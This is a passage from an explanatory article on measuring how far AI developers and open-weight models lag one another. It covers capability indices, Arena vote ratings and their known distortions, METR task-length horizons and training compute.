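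The advantage is that anyone can check the arithmetic and see what a point means. A gain of ten percentage points on Terminal-Bench-Science adds 1.5 points to the index. Adding a new model doesn't change other models' scores, whereas on the ECI it can.

But the index loses continuity when its tests change, which happens often. Artificial Analysis published nine versions of it in 2026, counting small corrections, and none of the nine current tests was in the January version in its present form. Artificial Analysis (2026) attributed the September revision to the pace of progress. The revision dropped GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions that top models had nearly mastered, and gave more weight to held-out tests to prevent gaming.

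Harder tests lower every model's score, so a plot of the published top scores would make AI appear to be getting worse. datamager noticed that the leading model had 69 points in August 2025 and 61 a year later, although the frontier had moved from GPT-5 to GPT-5.6. In October 2026 the leader, Claude Opus 5.5, had 58.

### A separate index for comparisons over time

Artificial Analysis still uses the weighted average to compare current models. In October 2026, together with version 5 of the Intelligence Index, it launched the Progress Index, the item response scale that Raschka's lags are based on. It now uses the Progress Index for its charts of progress over time, including those that compare open-weight with closed models.

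Two months earlier, datamager had built a similar index from the firm's published scores. It puts o1 at 1200 points, and the frontier had reached 1900 by August 2026. Once a model's index score is published, it never changes. The known abilities of existing models determine the difficulty of each new benchmark. Unlike Epoch's approach, datamager's can't use later evidence to correct earlier estimates, but a lag calculated with its index will still be the same next year.

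The datamager and Epoch scales are both item response scales, but they disagree about lags. datamager found that open-weight models reached GPT-5's level in January 2026, about five months after GPT-5 came out. In Epoch's May table, the first open-weight model above GPT-5 is Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April, more than eight months after GPT-5. Kimi K2.5 had come less than two points short of GPT-5 on Epoch's scale in January, and that difference may explain much of the three-month disagreement.

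### The revision of October 2026

In version 5, the best closed model led the best open-weight model by 12 points, up from 3. That comparison counts Kimi K3.1 Pro as open-weight, although its weights were not yet available. The best model that people could download when version 5 came out scored 32 points, 26 behind Claude Opus 5.5.

Artificial Analysis announced version 5 of its index as the first to rest mostly on private data, which makes up 60% of the weight. But more than half of the 12-point gap between Kimi and Claude Opus 5.5 comes from two tests that aren't private. On Terminal-Bench-Science, Kimi scored 34% and Claude scored 59%, a difference worth 3.75 points at the test's 15% weight. On HLE-Diamond they scored 37% and 68%, worth another 3.1 points. These scores don't support the idea that the gap arose mainly because private questions exposed open-weight models that had done well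 only on public ones.

Both tests were new to the index, although HLE-Diamond is a refined version of an exam already in it. Open-weight models also trailed on private tests. Kimi was 16 percentage points behind Opus 5.5 on CritPt's physics problems, and the best open-weight model on FrontierCode was 18 points behind. The privacy of these tests may well have contributed, but the choice of harder, different tasks seems to have mattered more.

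The change in points doesn't show that open-weight models had fallen further behind in time. The leaders' older models would also score lower on the new tests, so the date when one of them reached Kimi's level wouldn't necessarily change. On the Progress Index, Kimi had the shortest release-day lag of the five open-weight models in Raschka's comparison.

### Is one number enough?

Both kinds of index give each AI model a single number. In a weighted average, that number only summarizes the model's scores, but an item response model like Epoch's assumes that it determines how well the AI model should do on every test. If that were true, the most capable AI model would have the highest expected score on every test, and only noise could change the order.

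Claude Opus 5.5 leads on three of the nine tests in version 5, and five other models lead on the other six. Kimi leads on Terminal-Bench 4.0 with 67%, despite being 12 points behind overall. Noise could explain some of these results, since Terminal-Bench 4.0 has only 66 tasks, but it's less likely to explain a pattern that recurs across a company's models.

Ho and colleagues found such a pattern in their own errors. On the software repair tasks of SWE-Bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its capability predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On the image-based GeoBench, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better. They also cite an analysis by Epoch's Greg Burnham, who looked for the fewest dimensions that could describe nearly the same data. Two dimensions explained most of the variation. One roughly matches general capability. Burnham named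 the other "Claudiness" because models that score high on it are good at coding and poor at vision and mathematics, as Claude models tend to be.

One dimension is therefore a good approximation for models that are far apart, but a poor one for close rivals with different strengths. A model's ECI then depends partly on which skills the benchmarks cover. Ho and colleagues say their collection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning, and that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would in effect double its weight without adding information. The ECI's weights therefore also depend on people's choices, but they are harder to see than those in Artificial Analysis' table.

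Epoch AI offers a partial remedy with separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. According to its *Domain-specific ECI*, these indices keep the benchmark difficulties and slopes from the general index but re-estimate each model's capability using only one domain's tests. A model might score 160 on the mathematics index and 155 on the general index.

### The lag on an average and the average of the lags

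Researchers can combine benchmark scores into an index and measure one lag, or measure a lag on each benchmark and then combine the lags. *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) used both methods to measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones, and the results were very different.

On the Intelligence Index, the lag had been shrinking since about the summer of 2024. The lags that yaroslavvb calculated on this index had also fallen, from 9.8 months for DeepSeek V3 in December 2024 to 2.2 months for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Dborin, writing around June, drew a straight line through the lags and extended it until it reached zero, on 3 December 2026. This result gave Dborin's piece its title, which is not entirely serious.

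Dborin then repeated the look-up on each of 18 benchmarks that Artificial Analysis had measured. The lags averaged just under five months, and the trend in that average was almost flat over the whole period. On coding, open-weight models went from 15 months behind to one or two, but on most other tests their lag grew moderately.

The two results are compatible because the lag on an index depends more on tests where scores rise fast. Suppose an index is the plain average of two tests. The leader gains 10 points a month on coding and 1 point a month on physics, and a follower is one month behind on coding and nine months behind on physics. The follower is therefore 10 points behind on coding and 9 on physics, which puts it 9.5 points behind on the index. The leader gains 5.5 index points a month, so the lag on the index is 1.7 months, while the average of the two separate lags is five months.

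When progress on each test is steady, the general rule is:

index lag = Σ(w × v × L) ÷ Σ(w × v)

Here w is a test's weight in the index, v is the leader's speed on it in points a month, L is the lag on it, and Σ means the sum over all tests. The index lag is an average of the lags on the separate tests, weighted by w × v. In the example, coding counts ten times as much as physics. Dborin notes that a large part of models' total improvement had been in coding, the area where open-weight models caught up most, so the index lag could fall steeply while the typical lag stayed the same.

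The ECI assumes that one number determines a model's scores on all tests. If that were true, the leader would have passed the follower's level on every test at the same time. All 18 lags would then be roughly equal, apart from noise and the gaps between releases, and the two calculations would agree. But the lag is one or two months on coding and averages about five months overall, which is hard to reconcile with the assumption.

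The average of the lags on each test better shows how long a typical new ability stays exclusive to closed models, because slow-moving and fast-moving tests count equally. But the average depends on which tests are included, and a skill covered by several similar tests would count several times. The index lag is more useful to someone whose needs resemble the index's mix of tasks.

Dborin's extrapolation predicted that the gap would reach zero on 3 December 2026, but on that date the best open-weight model was still three months behind on the Progress Index. Dborin had used a different scale, the Intelligence Index, but no open-weight model led that index in the autumn either.

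## Ratings from users' blind votes

The makers of a capability index choose its tests, and that choice affects who leads. On Arena, a website for comparing AI models, users instead ask two anonymous models any question they like and vote for the better answer. The site turns the votes into a rating for each model. Arena began as a research project called Chatbot Arena at the University of California, Berkeley, and was later renamed LMArena and then Arena.

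Votes have some clear advantages over benchmarks. They have no answer key that could leak into training data, and nobody can train a model in advance on tomorrow's questions. Users also ask for the open-ended help that people want from chatbots in practice, which multiple-choice tests had failed to capture, as Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) concede in their otherwise critical study, *The Leaderboard Illusion*. Votes also place every model on the same scale. On 22 November 2026, the main text ranking of Arena (2026) covered 427 models, from LLaMA 13B of early 2023 to Google's new Gemini 4 Carbon, and was based on 9.2 million votes.

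### From a vote to a rating

A visitor to Arena writes a prompt and sees two answers side by side, from "Model A" and "Model B". The visitor then clicks one of four buttons: A is better, B is better, tie, or both are bad (*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, 2026). Arena chooses the pair and shows the models' names only after the vote, so a model's reputation can't influence the result. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a model needs at least 1,000 votes, and usually gets more, before it appears in the ranking.

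The share of votes that a model wins is not a fair rating, because some models face stronger opponents than others. Arena therefore uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952 that people also use to rank sports teams. If R is a model's rating, then:

chance that A beats B = 1/(1 + 10^(−(R_A − R_B)/400))

This is the logistic curve with different units. For a lead of 40 points, the exponent is −0.1, 10^−0.1 is 0.794, and 1/1.794 is 0.557, so the leader should win about 56% of the votes. A lead of 100 points means 64%, and a lead of 400 points means 91%, or odds of 10 to 1.

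A program finds the set of ratings that makes the recorded votes most probable. Shared opponents allow two models' ratings to be compared even if users have never voted between the two. If A wins 60% of its votes against B, its odds of winning are 1.5 to 1, which corresponds to a lead of about 70 points. If B also wins 60% against C, A should be about 141 points above C and win 69% of the votes between them.

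*Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes a calculation in which a tie counts as half a win for each side. A 56% win rate can therefore also mean 46 wins, 20 ties and 34 losses in every 100 votes.

### Why a percentage of a rating has no meaning

As with Epoch's index, only the differences between ratings matter, so the zero point is arbitrary. Chatbot Arena set it by giving an older model, Mixtral 8x7B, a rating of 1,114. Huang and colleagues gave that model a rating of 0 in their analysis, and the order of the models stayed the same.

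Stanford HAI's widely read *AI Index Report 2026* expresses leads as percentages of ratings. It says the performance gap between the United States and China "has effectively closed", and that the best American model leads by 2.7%. That model, Claude Opus 4.6, had 1,503 points in March 2026, and the Chinese model, Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, had 1,464. The 39-point difference is 2.7% of the Chinese model's rating.

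If Mixtral's rating had been set to 0 instead of 1,114, every rating would be 1,114 points lower. The two models would have 389 and 350 points, and the American lead would be 11%. If Mixtral's rating had been set to 10,000, the lead would be 0.4%. In all three cases, the votes would be the same and the formula would give the American model a predicted win rate of 56%.

Even with the zero point settled, the percentage depends on which model's rating one divides by. The report gives the best closed model's lead over the best open-weight model as 3.3% in its highlights and 3.4% in the main text. The first figure is the 49-point gap divided by the closed model's rating of 1,503, and the second is the gap divided by the open-weight model's rating of 1,454.

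Percentages also make large rating leads look trivial. Stanford HAI notes that the gap between the two countries stayed below 10% over the past year, but a 10% lead over a model with 1,464 points would be 146 points, enough to win 70% of the votes. Unlike these ratings, a percentage score on an ordinary benchmark has a real zero, although it misleads in other ways near the maximum.

### From points to months

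The methods for measuring a lag also work on ratings. Stanford HAI gives the best American model 1,405 points in February 2025 and 1,503 in March 2026, a gain of about 7.5 points a month. At that rate, a 39-point lead is equivalent to about five months.

Looking up past scores gives a similar answer. In October 2025, the top text model in LMArena's *Leaderboard Overview* was Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with 1,451 points, still short of 1,464. The first American model to pass 1,464 was probably one that joined the ranking in mid-November, such as Gemini 3 Pro, about four months before Stanford's comparison. So the gap described as "effectively closed" was four or five months, toward the low end of the range of 4 to 14 months that Epoch AI found between American and Chinese models.

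The gaps between the leading American developers are smaller. These are their best models in Arena's text ranking of 22 November 2026:

| Developer | Best model | Rating | Points behind Google | Google's expected win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini 4 Carbon | 1,527 | – | – |
| Meta | Muse Wonder | 1,512 | 15 | 52% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | 1,507 | 20 | 53% |
| OpenAI | none in the top 15 | 1,493 or less | 34 or more | 55% or more |

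This order is very different from the one on the capability indices. GPT-6 Astra was slightly ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 on Epoch's index but at least 9 points behind it in Arena's ranking, which had included Astra since September.

Measured in time, Anthropic and Meta were equally far behind Google on 22 November, although their scores differed by 5 points. The first Google model to match either company's score was Gemini 4 Argon, with 1,520 points. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) shows that it joined the text ranking on 30 September, so both companies were 53 days behind.

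Elsewhere in the ranking, a two-point difference changes the lag by more than seven months. A follower with 1,503 points would be nine months behind Anthropic, because Claude Opus 4.6 has that rating and joined the ranking in February. With 1,505 points it would be less than two months behind, because the first Anthropic model rated above that is Claude Opus 5.5, which joined in late September. The two-point difference is well within the margin of error, which for Opus 4.6 was 6 points either way after 12,000 votes, according to CodeSOTA's *AI Text Arena*, a copy of the ranking from March 2026.

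Dividing the lead by the speed of progress doesn't help much here, because the speed has varied so much. The top rating in a snapshot of Arena from about September 2026 is 1,506, only 3 points higher than in March. At that speed, a lead of 39 points would equal more than six years of progress. The top rating then rose by 21 points in roughly two months.

A look-up also relies on the ratings of old models, which may be based on old questions. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 models they studied had almost stopped appearing in votes. Meanwhile, the share of questions in languages other than English rose from 24% in April 2023 to 44% in January 2025. A retired model that was good at other languages would have gained from this change if users had still been voting on it.

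### Choosing the best of many private versions

Developers can test unreleased models on the site under code names. Singh and colleagues, several of whom work at Cohere, which has its own models in the ranking, examined records of 2 million votes. They found that Meta had tested 27 private versions shortly before it released Llama 4 in April 2025. Google had 10 private versions in the first three months of that year. A developer could see all the results and publish only the model that did best.

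Choosing the highest-rated of several versions raises the published rating even if all the versions are equally good, because each measured rating is partly luck and the highest will usually be a lucky one. To demonstrate this, the researchers entered the same model, Aya Vision 8B, twice. One copy got 1,069 points and the other 1,052, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of the larger Aya Vision 32B got 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them.

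The size of the advantage is in dispute. Singh and colleagues simulated it, but their paper gives a gain of about 100 points for 10 versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that these numbers depend entirely on how much variation the researchers assumed. LMArena's own analysis found a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, and this gain shrinks as new votes arrive. The response also notes that the ratings of the two identical copies were within each other's margins of error.

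LMArena is probably right about the part of the gain that comes from luck. On average, the highest-rated of ten identical models scores 1.5 standard errors above its true rating. The Aya ratings had margins of error of about 20 points, which implies a standard error of about 10, so choosing the best of ten would add some 15 points. A gain of 100 would require a standard error of about 65, far larger than Aya's. Even so, 11 points is more than half of Google's November lead over Anthropic.

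Choosing between versions that really differ can add much more. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical reply to the simulation, argues that this is acceptable because helping developers find their best model is part of a benchmark's job. But the version that voters like best is not necessarily the most capable, as Llama 4 shows. According to the conference abstract of *The Leaderboard Illusion*, one model entered the public ranking in second place after Meta's 27 private tests. It was a version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta had customized for human preference, and LMArena said in a statement quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2025) that Meta should have made this clearer. The version that Meta released to the public ranked 260th in November 2026, below Meta's older Llama 3.1 405B.

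Willison argues that if companies can test dozens of models on LMArena and quietly withdraw all but the best, they have an incentive to game the site. He was disappointed that LMArena's first reply didn't address this.

### Unequal access to the questions

Companies that take part also learn what users ask. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's models received 20.4% of all the data and Google's 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. LMArena replied that the paper undercounts open models, which make up 40.9% by LMArena's own statistics. Much of this disagreement arises because the paper separates open-weight models from fully open-source ones, and the two groups together come to 38.6%.

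The researchers then tested whether such data helps. They trained three copies of a small model that differed only in how much of the training data came from Arena. Another AI model judged their answers to 500 difficult Arena questions against those of Llama 3.1 8B:

| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on Arena questions | Score on MMLU (general knowledge) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
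| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

LMArena fairly objects that a fixed set of questions with an AI judge is not the same as the live site, and the result doesn't show how many rating points a company could gain. But it does show that a model can improve a great deal on the kind of question Arena's users ask without gaining general knowledge. The questions are also not all new, since 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 were repeated word for word in January. If closed developers benefit more from this, their ratings overstate their lead over open-weight models.

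Arena has changed some of its rules since then. In September 2025 it began to mark the rating of a privately tested model as preliminary until enough new votes arrive after its release. The new votes should remove most of the luck from a rating. Arena also keeps a public list of retired models and says it typically shows all public models equally often. But developers may still test several private versions and choose between them, and Arena still shares conversations from those tests with the developers.

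### How few votes decide first place

Huang and colleagues asked how many votes they would have to remove to change which model ranked first. Because trying every combination would take too long, they estimated how much each vote affects the difference between two models, removed the most influential votes and recalculated the ratings. On Chatbot Arena data, removing 0.003% of the votes was enough, which is one or two votes in a set of 50,000.

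This is less serious than it sounds, because the method looks for the most damaging votes, and random losses would do much less harm. It also succeeds most easily when two models are almost level and their order was uncertain anyway. The finding is a good reason to ignore who is first when the lead is a point or two, but it has little bearing on a lead of 40 points.

Deliberate interference is a more serious concern. Huang and colleagues cite other researchers' work in which a few hundred planted votes changed the top of the ranking. Since September 2025, Arena has filtered out users with statistically unusual voting patterns.

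### Correcting for style and length

Voters may prefer an answer because it is longer or better formatted. Arena corrects for this with style control, which adds these features to the Bradley-Terry formula. Arena's program then jointly estimates the ratings and how much each feature helps an answer win.

Suppose A's answers are twice as long as B's, and A wins 60% of the votes between them, a lead of 70 points. If doubling the length adds 40 points, as estimated from all the votes, A keeps a lead of 30. The formula therefore estimates that A would win 54% of the votes if both wrote answers of the same length. Stanford HAI's figures already include this correction, so longer answers alone don't explain the 39-point American lead.

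Arena has since used the same technique on other biases. In May 2026 it began to count votes from ordinary conversations that the site turns into comparisons partway through. In these votes, users favored the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model they had been talking to. Arena added a term to the formula for each bias.

A correction like this removes only the effects of features that someone has measured. Flattery and a confident tone can win votes without changing an answer's length or layout. The correction can also remove too much, since some longer answers win because they contain more useful information. The effect of style also varies with the task. In August 2025, Arena left the correction out of its online search ranking after noticing that style affected votes differently there.

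### When voters can't tell which answer is right

Correcting for style cannot make up for what voters don't know. Surge AI, a company that sells human-made data for AI training, checked 500 votes and disagreed with 52% of them. It describes users choosing answers that looked impressive over correct ones. Surge has a commercial interest in expert judgement, and 500 votes are few, but random voting would produce about the same rate of disagreement. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) draws a milder conclusion from other studies, that votes favor answers that seem helpful but do little to ensure that they are true.

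Hard questions are also rare. Expert questions made up 5.5% of all prompts when Arena introduced a separate ranking for them in November 2025. If a leader gave the better answer to every expert question and equaled its follower on the rest, it would win 52.8% of all votes and lead by 19 points, provided voters always recognized the better expert answer. If they recognized it half the time and guessed otherwise, the lead would fall to 10 points. The follower could cancel that lead by winning 51.5% of the votes on the other questions, perhaps just by being more pleasant.

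This may be why the top of the ranking hardly changed for much of 2026, and why Anthropic's models have such similar scores. Claude Fable 5.2 was the frontier model in Raschka's comparison, but Arena's voters put it one point below Claude Opus 4.6, which is nine months older. Anthropic very likely improved its models in that time, but the scores probably don't show it because most visitors ask questions that both models answer well.

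Better voters or harder questions help somewhat. Huang and colleagues found that rankings from MT-bench, a smaller comparison with expert judges and carefully written questions, were notably harder to overturn than Chatbot Arena's. LMArena's *Studying the Frontier* recommends the expert ranking for telling the best models apart. But users still cast the votes in that ranking, and they often ask difficult questions because they don't know the answers.

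Arena now puts the question "Which model is the best at everyday chat?" above its text ranking, and the votes are good evidence on that. They are much weaker evidence of which developer is ahead in research mathematics or in finding security flaws. Votes should be more reliable where users can check the result themselves, since someone who can't read code can still see whether a web page works. In June 2026, Arena added a ranking of AI agents that relies partly on what users do next, such as downloading the finished file or asking the agent to try again.

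## Comparing the length of tasks that agents can finish

Unlike Arena ratings and Epoch's index, a length of time has a natural zero point, so two companies' results can be compared as a ratio. If one company's agent can finish software tasks that take a person two hours, and another's can finish only one-hour tasks, the first company is ahead by a factor of two, whatever unit of time is used.

METR compares AI agents by the length of the tasks they can finish. An agent is a model that uses tools, such as a command line, and works through a task in many steps. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), a podcast interview with a METR researcher, gives the example of Claude Opus 4.5, which has a 50% time horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they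 complete, so this figure doesn't mean that the model can work alone for that long.

Task length also has no upper limit in principle, whereas a percentage score stops at 100. The leaders' horizons have grown quite steadily. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) puts the doubling time at seven months since 2019, and possibly four months in 2024. If horizons keep doubling at a fixed rate, a given ratio between two models' horizons corresponds to a lead of the same number of months.

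### From timed people to a horizon

METR first estimates how long each task takes a person. It hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, averaging about five years of experience, and gives them generally the same instructions and tools as the agents. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, so attempts of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, count about four human attempts per task. For 29% of the 228 tasks, METR had no valid measurement and used an expert's estimate instead.

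METR then runs each agent six times on every task, and a program scores the results. Staff check suspicious runs for cheating. The last step is to fit a logistic curve to the results:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = α − β × log2(t)

p is the agent's chance of success, t is how long the task takes a person, and ln is the natural logarithm. α reflects the agent's ability, and β determines how quickly its odds of success fall as tasks get longer. Because the formula uses the logarithm of t, going from one hour to two has the same effect as going from four hours to eight. The right-hand side is zero at the 50% horizon, which is 2^(α/β). At the 80% horizon, the odds of success are 4 to 1.

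Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model that Moonshot AI released in November 2025, had a 50% horizon of 58 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15. The second is about a quarter of the first, so halving the task's length twice raised the odds from 1 to 4. Each doubling of length therefore halved Kimi's odds:

| Time the task takes a person | Odds of success | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 4 to 1 | 80% |
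| 29 minutes | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| 58 minutes | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 1 hour 56 minutes | 1 to 2 | 33% |
| 3 hours 52 minutes | 1 to 4 | 20% |

These are averages over many tasks. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### From a ratio to a lag

Two models' horizons and a doubling time give the lag:

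lag = doubling time × log2(leader's horizon ÷ follower's horizon)

The logarithm is the number of doublings between the two models' horizons. If the leader's horizon is four times as long as the follower's, the follower is two doublings behind. At five months per doubling, the lag is ten months.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) applies this to closed and open-weight models. Its September edition uses a simplified fit to METR's data to estimate that open-weight models lag closed models by 4.4 months. From that lag, it calculates that closed models' horizons, which double every 5.5 months, are 1.74 times as long as open-weight models'. Converting the ratio back gives the same lag (the base-2 logarithm of 1.74 is 0.8, and 5.5 × 0.8 = 4.4), but this is not additional evidence for the lag because the ratio was calculated from it.

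In Mozilla's fit, the horizons of open-weight models double every 3.9 months, faster than those of closed models. The forward-looking lag is therefore only 3.9 × 0.8, or 3.1 months. If both trends continued, open-weight models would catch up in about eleven months, but Dborin's forecast extended a trend in the same way and failed.

Mozilla develops open-source software, and a short lag supports its argument that open models have "caught up" on capability and price. Its report lists areas where closed models lead, but it summarizes the horizons by saying that both kinds of model can do tasks under eight hours and neither can do tasks over twelve. This suggests that success drops suddenly as tasks get longer, when it falls gradually. Mozilla gives the closed model Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, so a ratio of 1.74 gives the open-weight follower one of 6.9 hours. If their odds of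 success fall with task length as Kimi's did, the leader would complete 60% of eight-hour tasks and the follower 46%. On 24-hour tasks, they would complete 33% and 22%.

The data on open-weight models are also sparse. METR's log runs to May 2026, but the last open-weight model in it is Kimi K2 Thinking, and eight hours is three doublings above that model's horizon. Mozilla's estimate of the lag on tasks of 8 to 12 hours must therefore depend heavily on extrapolation.

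### The few followers that METR has measured

METR added DeepSeek-R1 to its results in March 2025, DeepSeek-V3 and some of Alibaba's Qwen models in June, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b in August and Kimi K2 Thinking in November. Every later entry is a closed American model. The results do not include DeepSeek V4 Pro, whose lag is in dispute.

METR typically needs at least one to two weeks to measure a model, and it prioritizes evaluations that inform risk assessments. For open-weight models, it must also find an outside host that runs the model correctly and keeps no record of the private tasks. A faulty host can make a model look weaker than it is.

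METR added Kimi K2 Thinking and OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on the same day, 19 November 2025, which makes Kimi a good test of the conversion. METR first gave the OpenAI model a horizon of 162 minutes, with an interval of 75 to 350 minutes, in a post that OpenAI had the right to review and approve. Two months later, METR's table listed it at 173 minutes, which is three times Kimi's horizon, or 1.58 doublings.

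To turn the doublings into months, we need a doubling time, and METR has published several. METR (2026) compared its original tasks with a revised set, called Time Horizon 1.1, and calculated the speed of progress from different starting years:

| Trend since | Doubling time, original tasks | Kimi's lag | Doubling time, revised tasks | Kimi's lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 10 months | 196 days | 10 months |
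| 2023 | 165 days | 9 months | 131 days | 7 months |
| 2024 | 109 days | 6 months | 89 days | 5 months |

The choice of doubling time alone changes the lag by a factor of two.

Looking up the first model to match Kimi's horizon of 58 minutes avoids this choice. On the original tasks, which METR used to measure Kimi, Claude 3.7 Sonnet (released 24 February 2025) had a horizon of 56 minutes and OpenAI's o3 (released 16 April) had one of 94. Strictly, o3 was the first to reach 58 minutes, so Kimi was seven months behind on 19 November. If we count Claude 3.7 Sonnet as a match, the lag is nearly nine months. Its two-minute shortfall is far too small to be meaningful, since METR's interval for the model ran from 28 to 94 minutes.

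The conversion should use how fast the leaders advanced after passing the follower's level. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the horizon doubled about every 165 days, which matches the trend since 2023 on the original tasks. But Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 five days after GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and METR estimated its horizon at 289 minutes on the original tasks. If the measurement ends with Opus 4.5 instead, the doubling time is 115 days over almost the same nine months.

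The best estimate of Kimi's lag is seven to nine months. This is longer than Mozilla's figure of 4.4 months, but it describes one model in November 2025, and the gap may have narrowed since. It is close to Epoch AI's average of seven months between Chinese and American models.

The formula can also compare two leading firms. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon was 1.67 times that of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. At 165 days per doubling, that gives Anthropic a four-month lead over OpenAI. But the intervals, 110 to 1,268 minutes for Anthropic's model and 81 to 411 minutes for OpenAI's, overlap too much to show that Anthropic was ahead.

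### Horizons longer than the tasks

The estimates become less certain as models approach the longest tasks. The first three rows below are METR's figures from January 2026. The last is from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), written two days after METR corrected a statistical mistake in its estimates.

| Model | 50% horizon in hours | 95% interval in hours | Top of interval ÷ bottom |
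|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 2.0 | 1.2–3.4 | 2.7 |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 | 2.0–8.0 | 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 | 2.8–12.2 | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 | 5.3–66 | 12 |

The interval for Opus 4.6 covers almost 16 months of progress at 131 days per doubling. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the figure of 12 hours literally, because the suite has few very long tasks and the human completion times for many of those are guesses. To find the length at which an agent fails half the time, METR needs enough tasks on which the agent fails. When an agent passes most of the longest tasks, its horizon could be slightly longer than those tasks or several times as long.

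METR tried to fix this with Time Horizon 1.1. It added 73 tasks and removed 15, bringing the total from 170 to 228, and the number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. The top of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But METR had timed people on only five of the 31 long tasks, and METR's *Progress Report* (2026) soon described the new suite as nearly saturated too. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it noted that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable on these tasks.

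Suppose a leader has a horizon of at least 16 hours and a follower has a horizon of four hours. The follower is at least two doublings behind, but it could easily be three or four, so converting doublings into time gives only a minimum lag. The lag can still be measured by looking up when a leader first reached four hours. In METR's January figures, that was 24 November 2025, when Claude Opus 4.5 came out. The shortage of very long tasks therefore matters less for a backward-looking lag than the shortage of measured followers.

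The revision made the second shortage worse. METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models, and one reason for leaving a model out was that it was far from the frontier at release. That criterion makes sense for a chart of the frontier, but it excludes most followers.

Changing the tasks also changed the leads between models that METR did re-estimate. GPT-5's horizon went from 1.6 to 2.1 times that of Claude Opus 4, because its estimate rose by 55% and Claude's by 18%. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

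### Errors that cancel out in a ratio

Some well-known objections to time horizons concern their absolute length, and matter less when comparing two models. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in the human times, and concluded that a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. The ratio of the leader's horizon to the follower's would still be correct, because both would be off by the same factor. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

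An error that grows with task length would not cancel out when the leader is compared with a follower. ErnestScribbler suspects that METR may have had more skilled people attempt the harder tasks, but couldn't test this without more data. They would finish those tasks faster than the people who did the easier ones would have, so METR would underestimate the length of hard tasks. The leader's horizon would then be too short relative to the follower's, and the lead would look too small.

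Equal ratios also don't always represent equal gains in ability. Nguyen and Fithian replaced the straight line in METR's formula with a flexible curve, which predicted success on held-out data better. They found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes differ little in difficulty for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. If a follower is at 5 minutes and the leader is at 20, a doubling time of 131 days puts them almost nine months apart, although a small improvement might be enough for the follower to catch up. Outside that range the relationship is close to a straight line, so this problem affects older and weaker models more than Kimi K2 Thinking and its successors.

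*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR horizons, extrapolated from ECI scores, with the length of real tasks that models complete inside AI companies. At 80% success, the estimated horizons are 33 times as long as the tasks at OpenAI and 41 times as long as those at Google. This is a strong reason not to read a horizon as the amount of office work that an agent can take over. METR also warns that its tasks are much cleaner than most paid work, and that the stated times are how long a newcomer would need, not someone who already knows the project.

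Messy work would leave the lead unchanged if it shortened every model's horizon by the same factor of 33, but it could well hurt some models more than others. METR found similar exponential growth in fields outside software, but very different horizons. A follower that had concentrated on coding would look closer to the leader on METR's tasks than in most other work.

METR has begun to test for this kind of difference. On 20 November 2026 it published a larger revision, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that they are getting harder to measure. The revision includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one, models had to design new tests of AI for METR's researchers, who judged none of the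 designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Tasks like these extend the comparison to judgement, but a task that every model fails can't yet distinguish a leader from its followers.

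## Comparing training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It measures what the developer put in, whereas benchmarks, votes and timed tasks measure what the model can do and depend on someone's choice of questions. Epoch AI calls training compute a useful proxy for capability because models trained with more of it tend to score higher. The European Union's AI Act uses a threshold of 10^25 operations to identify models that may pose systemic risks.

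A developer can raise a model's benchmark score by training it on similar questions, but this doesn't make the training run any larger. Training compute also has no maximum value. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the compute used to train the largest language models has grown about 10,000-fold since 2020, and the same scale covers the whole period.

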